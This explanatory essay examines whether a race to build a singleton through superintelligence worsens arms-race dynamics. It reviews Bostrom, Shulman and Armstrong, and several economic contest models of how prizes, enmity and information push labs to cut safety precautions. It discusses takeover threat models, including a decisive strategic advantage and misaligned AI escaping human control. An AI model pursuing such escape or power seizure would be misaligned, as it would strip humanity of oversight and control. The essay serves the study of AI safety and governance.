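# Racing to build the first singleton: whether the attempt worsens the competition it is meant to end

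## What a singleton is, why some want one, and the objection

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level and no rival able to overturn it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's long-term future in the early 2000s. Much of the interest in singletons comes from the possibility that a powerful enough AI might become that agency, or make whoever controls it that agency. People who favour a singleton hope it would end some kinds of competition that nobody wants but nobody can leave, such as arms races. Critics object that trying to build one first is itself an arms race, and that it would cause the harms a singleton is meant to prevent.

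According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency counts as a singleton depends on who else can reach it, so a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

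Many arrangements fit this description. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it could take over the world. Bostrom also describes a singleton with no ruler, based on a moral code under which followers favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can spot and punish cheats, the holdouts do better by joining, and it spreads to everyone. If the code prescribes enough, world society then acts as a unit. A singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain as many quarrelling parties as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background rules so lightly that people hardly noticed it. All of these singletons could solve coordination problems on a global scale.

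Two states that are each developing a dangerous weapon can face a coordination problem even if both would rather that neither had it. Each would stop if it knew that the other had stopped. But neither can see well enough into the other's laboratories to know, nobody above them can punish cheating, and a state that stopped alone would be at the other's mercy. So both continue. An agency above them could inspect the laboratories and punish cheating, which would let each state safely keep a promise to stop.

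Ordinary treaties might serve the same purpose, but Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an extended abstract on AI arms races, expected them to work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas AI research, as they saw it then, needed only skilled people and computers. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty faces sanctions afterwards, while a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid progress in which AI systems design their own successors) might become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

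Several of the problems Bostrom wants a singleton to solve are races to the bottom, in which each party gives up something they all value because those who keep it fall behind. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the example of digital workers, programs with minds whose welfare might matter. Each owner has reason to keep copying them until another copy would earn no more than the cost of its electricity and hardware. If a country passed a law to protect them, the business would move abroad. On weapons, the paper argues that if some future technology makes it cheap to engineer a devastating organism and ruinously expensive to guard against one, somebody will probably release one eventually, and the risk grows with the number of independent parties that have access to the technology.

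Bostrom himself acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today, a badly run state loses ground to its neighbours, and its people can emigrate or copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to compete with it, take in its people or show them a better way. He still judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

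### Agreeing to a singleton and winning one

There are three separate questions about a singleton: whether people would do well under one, whether the world could set one up by agreement, and whether some country or company should try to become one by building superintelligence before its rivals do. People who answer yes to the first question can easily assume that the answer to the third is also yes.

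How well people would live under a singleton depends on who or what directs it. Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that one can want a singleton and still oppose a small group capturing the future, because a great many people may direct an agency that solves coordination problems. States could also form a singleton by agreement, handing powers to a common body as their shared problems got worse, and no party would have to beat another to it. The precedent is discouraging, because the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both came out of world wars.

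A singleton can also form when one party gets so far ahead in AI that it can stop everyone else from catching up, and then holds power whether or not anyone consented. Bostrom warned in 2005 that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky in a world where the opponents have real power, though he added that trying to prevent one could be costly too. The objection applies only to this route. Someone may believe that a well-made singleton would be the best thing that could happen and still think that a contest to make it would be a disaster. Trying to win risks a dangerous arms race. It also risks a single state or group using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess the rest of humanity. Bostrom lists both among the things that a singleton would avert.

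### How large a lead would be enough

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive task. Being first to build it would matter so much because the lead might be what Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or power large enough to let its holder take control over all others. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace summarised how he thought such a lead could arise. In past technological contests, the front-runner has been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If AI speeds up its own development, a project that began just behind the leader may have a far less capable system by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

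Shulman and Armstrong made the same point with nuclear history. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme and Britain had formally taken part in it. Gaps of several years were not enough for the United States to keep its monopoly. They argued that a gap of months during an intelligence explosion could leave the follower many technological generations behind.

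The number of generations depends on the speed-up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead equals about five years of ordinary progress. That is a large lead, but a nuclear power five years behind still has its missiles. At a hundred times the ordinary rate, the same six months would equal fifty years, and the side that was behind would be in serious danger. So the claim that the winner takes everything requires either a very steep acceleration or a lead longer than a few months.

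Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, doubted that a small group could form a singleton. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than everybody else combined, and normally sells or leases its technology. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a programme that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, so his objection applies much more strongly to a start-up than to a superpower.

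Military writers are divided too. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that a wonder weapon might override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems, but cautions that comparing superintelligence to the atomic bomb may exaggerate how soon it would have its effects. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker.

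### The objection, step by step

The worry that competition would undermine efforts to make AI safe is older than the present AI industry. By 2009, several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down so that there would be time to make intelligent machines safe. Their opponents replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how far AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect. Two years later, he and Stuart Armstrong argued that an accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one party. They expected the most optimistic or cavalier powers to take the lead.

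Bostrom discusses the race in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarises his concern that several projects close to success may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning if the first stands to gain a great deal. He proposed early collaboration, under the principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The book also describes a simple mathematical model of the race. Shulman and Armstrong had announced a model of this kind in 2011, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, journal version 2016) works one out in more depth. In one of the fullest recent statements of the worry, Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for a country that races: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or everybody may lose control of the AI.

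Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. The first party to reach superintelligence takes nearly everything, so it pays to arrive first.
2. Contenders therefore go faster.
3. To go faster, they take fewer precautions.
4. The size of the prize draws in more contenders.
5. Rivals who expect to lose grow alarmed and try to block the leader.

To race, contenders must believe that the winner will take nearly everything and that they might win, but these beliefs need not be true. Even if Christiano is right about how technologies spread, two governments that disagreed with him would still race. This is why the Effective Altruism Forum's article *AI race* treats public talk of a winner-take-all contest as a possible hazard in itself, likely to hinder cooperation.

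The prize can speed up the contenders only if extra money, staff and computing would help them finish significantly sooner, and the contest is close enough for the time saved to matter. A leader ten years ahead of its nearest rival gains little by hurrying. The contenders must also be able to work faster than they already do. Companies that are already working as fast as they can for commercial reasons cannot respond much to a larger prize.

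A race discourages precautions only if they take extra time or reduce performance. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six more months to install and test after the AI otherwise works. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to one that doesn't. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on the book in *Superintelligence 28*, was less sure that safety and capability conflict in this way. Customers may reward careful firms, and an AI that has to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful.

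New contenders must believe that they have a chance and be able to afford entry. Open publication helps them. Bostrom reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. A large enough field will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Governments may also enter by taking over private projects once they see what is at stake. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks) in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. The count suggests that entry was cheap in 2020, but it is weak evidence that the hope of world dominance drew anybody in.

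Rivals will try to block a leader only if they notice the attempt, believe it could succeed, and have some means of stopping it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also leads them to underrate the danger from the AI itself. Once policymakers do believe in superintelligence, a race for a singleton gives them less room for compromise than an ordinary arms race. Some arms-control agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* raises the possibility that a race for a lasting monopoly offers no comparable basis for restraint. Rivals can tolerate second place when the leader can't disarm them, but much less easily when the leader aims to prevent anyone from ever challenging it again.

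The objection depends on some of these steps more than others. It would fail if nobody believed in the prize. But even if no new contenders joined, two existing ones could still race each other into carelessness. Alarm can also speed up the race, since a rival that cannot stop the leader may decide that its only hope is to overtake it.

The main reply is that somebody will win this race whether or not careful people take part, so it had better be a careful party. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in June 2024 when he urged the United States to compete hard for superintelligence. He added that a healthy lead would allow time for safety work.

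## How the size of the prize sets the pace of development

The objection starts from the claim that the more a contender gains by arriving first, the faster it will go. The simplest test is the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent-seeking, the money and effort that people put into winning privileges such as a monopoly. In the model, several contestants spend money to win one prize, nobody gets a refund, and each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

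Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that there are two contestants. If each spends 25, each has an even chance and comes out 25 ahead on average. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A contestant that goes up to 30 comes out 24.5 ahead, and one that drops to 20 comes out 24.4 ahead. For n equal contestants and a prize V, as Corchón shows in *The theory of contests*, each one's spending settles at

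$$\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}.$$

Adding a third contestant lowers each one's spending to 22.2, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but raises total spending from 50 to 66.7. If the prize doubles to 200, these amounts double, so two contestants spend 50 each and three spend 44.4 each.

Corchón also covers a version in which a number, ε, measures how strongly spending affects the result. When ε is zero, the prize is awarded by lottery and nobody spends anything. When ε is one, the contest is the one just described. In between, each contestant spends ε times the amount in the formula, so making a contest more decisive has the same effect on spending as enlarging its prize. A race for a singleton might differ from a race for a market in both decisiveness and the size of the prize.

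A larger prize may raise spending more than speed, because each extra bit of speed may cost more than the last. If cost rises with the square of effort, the formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) implies that contestants spend half as large a share of the prize as they would if cost rose in proportion to effort, and that doubling the prize raises their effort by about 41 per cent. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a contest with many awards in which, with the same rising costs, doubling the award doubles effort and quadruples expense. Contestants can then spend more in total than all the awards are worth. People in laboratory contests often overspend too, according to experiments reviewed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*. A larger prize raises effort in all these models, but the size of the increase varies a good deal between them.

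Economists have also modelled races for a patent, where timing decides who wins. In one of the first such models, *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) found that as more firms join, each spends less, yet the invention arrives earlier. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, which includes joint work with Christopher Harris, found that rivals compete hard while they are close and ease off once one has a clear lead.

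### A race in which the contenders might destroy the prize

Hurrying in a patent race costs only money, but a lab that hurries towards superintelligence may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this danger in a model of a contest between three AI labs. The contest takes place during a takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

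Each lab has a stock of computing power, or compute, that doubles every six months. It chooses what share to use for capability research, which makes its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Quadrupling the compute used for capability research only doubles the pace of progress, and a slower lab does its later work with more compute. Cutting the capability research share from 50 to 25 per cent therefore delays a lab by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

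Misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Part of this danger comes from each month a model of a given capability is in use, and part from each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge lowers both. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A lab that goes slowly knows more when it reaches the dangerous levels, but spends longer at each. Labs that put half their compute into research finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

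The labs compete for a commercial prize, Π, and each also has a business worth B that it keeps even if it loses. If lab i arrives at date T_i, its chance of the prize is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\kappa T_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa T_j}}.$$

κ measures how decisive the contest is. At zero, arrival dates make no difference, and at very high values the first to arrive is almost sure to win. Gan uses 0.075 a month. At that value, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, so the contest is far from winner-take-all. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all three businesses.

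### The hurdle for one more month of delay

A lab deciding whether to wait another month has to weigh the gain in safety against what it loses in the contest. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's total value, or three times the value of one lab's business (B). When the labs are level, each can expect a third of the prize plus its own business, or 2B in all. Waiting a month lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 0.05B, or 2.5 per cent. It loses another 0.25 per cent because it gets everything a month later, for a total loss of 2.75 per cent.

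The safety gain would have to be worth at least that much to the lab. But a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, and each lab counts only its own loss, so it gives the danger from its own speed only a third of its proper weight. It will therefore wait only if waiting reduces the hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, and π for the prize's share of the industry's value, the hurdle is

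$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

For three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle. The hazard externality, the part of the danger that the lab ignores because it falls on others, adds 0.50, and the contest adds the remaining 7.5.

Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all the labs, at the level that is best for them jointly. No lab loses ground by slowing down, because they all slow down together, and the shared level reflects the whole danger. Under this rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25 per cent of hazard, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule. The takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 6 per cent, much more than one lab achieves by slowing down alone.

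The 69-month figure is neither a forecast nor a practical proposal. Under the rule, labs put only 0.06 per cent of their compute into research, and they still finish because their compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime. Probably no one would keep buying chips at that rate for labs that had almost stopped improving their models. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best possible result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

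### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The contest's share of that difference depends on whether one first removes the contest or the labs' disregard for the danger to each other. If a lottery awards the prize but each lab still ignores the danger to the others, the labs cut research to 0.33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, so the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference. If the contest continues but each lab must take into account all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Ending the contest then removes the remaining 39 per cent of the difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

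The size of the prize and a lab's neglect of the danger multiply each other's effect on how much risk the lab will take. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much risk for any given private gain, and building the first singleton is by far the largest gain available.

With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 per cent of the difference when it is counted first and 20 per cent when it is counted second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality explains more of the difference than the contest does. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 per cent, discounting and the externality push labs past 50 per cent research even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 5 to 10 per cent, although, unlike the model, the researchers were not assuming a full-speed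 takeoff. Someone who thinks advanced AI is fairly safe therefore has less reason to attribute the pace of development to the prize.

None of these figures is an estimate of how real labs behave. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose κ to produce that share. This choice is largely why the contest makes up most of the hurdle. The more informative result is that if speed is so dangerous, impatience and disregard for others can't by themselves explain why anyone would go that fast.

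The result does not hold under some changes to the assumptions. Safety research must produce something useful during a delay. If it didn't, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The takeoff must also last more than about 13 months at full speed. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, which strengthens the case for hurrying. Then no value of κ keeps the labs at 50 per cent research, because a lab whose rivals chose that share would do better either to almost stop or to go at full speed. The same is true if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from building stronger ones.

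### What a larger prize changes

The table shows the effect of changing the prize or the decisiveness of the contest while everything else stays the same. Research cannot go above 95 per cent of compute, because 5 per cent is always reserved for safety.

| Case in Gan's model | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize goes by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
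| Prize a third as large, or contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Baseline | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize three times as large | 12.0 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Labs speed up sharply as the prize grows, until they reach their maximum speed. From the baseline, a prize only about a fifth larger would raise the research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Tripling the prize brings labs to maximum speed, and making the contest twice as decisive takes them no further. Going from the baseline to maximum speed saves 3.4 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, whereas shrinking the prize to a third lowers that chance by 26 points.

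The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership. The paper does not discuss world dominance, so applying the model to a singleton is an extension, though a fairly natural one. A company that loses a market usually keeps some business, but one that loses to a singleton keeps only what the singleton allows, which might be nothing. This raises π, the prize's share of what is at stake. If the first to reach superintelligence can stop everyone else from catching up, κ rises too.

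In Gan's model, labs speed up when the winner's prize grows relative to what the losers keep. If the prize and the losers' businesses both became ten times as valuable, the labs would behave exactly as before, because they would also lose ten times as much in a catastrophe. The promise of a vast future would therefore not by itself speed them up. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, doubling the prize doubles the spending.

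Even if the losers kept nothing, π could only rise from 0.5 to 1, which would double the contest's part of the hurdle. For labs already at the baseline, that would add the same 6 points as before. But if they had been competing for the smaller prize in the table, with 8 per cent of compute in research and a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, a contest that left the losers with nothing would push them to the limit and add more than 30 points. The harm done by aiming for a singleton therefore depends on how hard the contenders were already racing.

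The model takes the growth of compute as given, so labs can only move chips from one use to another. A government willing to spend whatever it takes to win could get around the speed limit by buying more chips or taking them from others. Tullock's contest, which puts no cap on spending, may describe that part of the race better.

### More contenders

A larger prize may also attract new contenders. When Gan's model has two labs, they face a hurdle of 5.0 per cent a month and put 11 per cent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. Adding a third lab raises that chance to the baseline's 75 per cent, and adding a fourth pushes all of them to maximum speed. In this model, adding a third lab does more damage than tripling the prize for three labs already racing.

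That comparison assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new lab instead adds its own full share of danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows. But in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, the total danger still rose with every added lab.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms split limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though each expects artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well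 try to win.

That critical number also determines whether more money makes the race safer. Better-funded firms always arrive sooner. When there are few firms, they also spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the danger, but when there are many, the extra money increases it. Adding a publicly funded project that put safety first could reduce the danger by encouraging its competitors to be more careful. This gives some support to people who want a careful party in the race, provided that party holds back when others pull ahead.

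### When contenders can watch each other

The labs in Gan's model choose their research share only once, at the start, and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also decide only once. Real contenders can see a rival slow down and do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold moves forward at a fixed speed, g, while the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

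A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms do not stay in step with safety, and racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If λ is above (1−g)α, non-stop racing is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for the firms to pace themselves by keeping their capability level with the safety threshold. If λ is between those two values, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

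One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, and is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going when neither firm expects the other to stop.

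In this model, a bigger prize can mean a higher α, a higher β or both. A higher α raises both cutoffs, so firms keep racing at levels of danger that would otherwise have stopped them. A higher β lowers only the first cutoff, which makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger but no more certain. The range between the cutoffs, where the outcome depends on expectations, is (1−g)β wide. In a race to build a singleton, β would presumably be very high, since the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If so, the outcome would depend on trust over a much wider range of dangers. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

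Trust is harder to maintain when progress is secret. If a rival can see only the models a firm has released, the firm can race in private and build a lead before the rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. An outside evaluator who reported on the firms' internal models would help by exposing cheating sooner.

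*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same economists, in which a firm that stops cannot start again and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. It finds that even a monopolist would take some risk for profit, so competition does not account for all of the risk. When the danger is low relative to the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Two firms then do stop if they see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain, and they always do so if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

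At moderate levels of trust, however, faster news can rule out an early halt that both firms would have accepted when news was slower, because each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The early halt becomes possible again only when news arrives faster still.

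## How competition reduces safety precautions: a model

The labs in Gan's model hurry, but they never cut the share of compute that goes to safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. This model leaves out time and money, and it applies to any technology race where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so choosing complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 5, capabilities can differ by up to five points, while skimping on safety can gain a team at most one. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can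 win by being reckless enough.

Only the winner's precautions matter. With probability s its AI works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that hits every team. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The number e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it regards a rival's success as exactly as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each one's expected payoff is

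$$P(\text{win})\times s_{\text{own}}+P(\text{lose})\times(1-e)\times s_{\text{rival}}.$$

### Two teams that know nothing about their strength

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their own people and resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its score rises by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 per cent, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach s = 0.5, where any further cut would lose at least as much through disasters as it gained through wins. Each then expects 0.25, half of what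 each would expect with complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If the enmity drops to 0.5, a loser still gets half of what the winner gets. With complete safety on both sides, each team has an expected payoff of 0.75. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff to 0.738, so neither team cuts and there is no disaster.

The general result follows from the same comparison. When all n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is ε/n, because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

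$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

and if μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

### What happens when teams learn more

Suppose next that each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{e(n-1)+1},$$

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. In the two-team example with e = 1, a team's safety is half its capability. A weak team seldom wins, so it gives up little by being reckless. But its recklessness brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, which then have less room for precautions. Even the strongest possible team, with x = 1, is only as careful as both teams were when they knew nothing. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

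If every team knows every team's capability, what counts is the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To win, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the second team can get just under s − Δ by undercutting it, or (1 − e)s by letting it win. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

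again with a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. Averaged over every gap that might arise, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent in the first case and 42 per cent in the second.

| Chance of disaster, two teams, μ = 1 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 56% |
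| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% |

The risk of disaster in the model is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, whatever the other values. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm. Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well can lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk at μ = 1 and e = 0.5, because some leaders discover that they can be careful and still win, but raises it when capability matters more. At μ = 5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nothing, 5 per cent if they know only their own capability and 19 per cent if everything is public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only when every team is weak. With full information, two strong teams that find they are level will both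 cut their precautions.

Nobody can stop a laboratory from knowing how capable it is, so the practical choice is between the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and secrecy when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### More teams, and more reward for recklessness

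With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent when the teams have no information, and from 67 to 83 per cent in the other two conditions. This agrees with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. If everyone's capability is public, the chance instead rises from 10 per cent with two teams to 22 per cent with five.

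The danger always falls as μ rises. When μ is so low that capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions, and disaster is certain. The technology largely determines μ, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest raising it by steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gives a team little advantage.

### Why the prospect of a singleton raises enmity

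Raising enmity never makes the race safer in this model, and usually makes it more dangerous. The word suggests hatred, but a team can have high enmity without any ill will. If V is the value of winning, L the value of losing to a rival whose AI works, and D the value of a disaster, then

$$e=\frac{V-L}{V-D}.$$

Suppose a disaster is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 8. Enmity is then 0.2. It rises to 0.8 if losing is worth only 2, or if losing is still worth 8 but winning is worth 40. A bigger prize can therefore do as much harm as a worse defeat if the loser gets no share of the increase.

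Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two sources of enmity. The first is existing rivalry. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is how much the technology changes the balance of power. Even a bitter enemy's new fighter jet leaves a state only slightly worse off, so neither side has much reason to build one recklessly.

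A singleton increases the second kind because it leaves the loser at the winner's mercy, so even states on fairly good terms could have high enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar quantity, the winner's advantage, to distinguish a cooperative race from one in which the loser faces geopolitical subordination.

The prospect of a singleton raises enmity, but how much depends on what the losers expect the winner to do. If they trust it to govern mildly and share the benefits, L may be close to V and enmity low, even though one party holds all the power. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a windfall clause, a promise to share very large profits. Enmity is also low if a contender thinks a disaster would be far worse than subordination, a case Roussel and colleagues explore. It comes close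 to 1 only if the loser sees little difference between foreign rule and catastrophe.

### When luck decides part of the race

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which makes small differences in safety very valuable. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model of two states, if k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

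The number m measures how decisive the race is, as κ does in Gan's model. As m grows very large, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by giving up safety. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two once decisiveness (m) exceeds 6. Below that, a state that knows a rival is close behind gains little from a small cut in safety, so it stays fairly careful. Under private knowledge, states that know only that they are weak keep taking risks.

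Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own arsenal quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. However, the example is about how many missiles each state built, so it provides little evidence about how carefully they built them.

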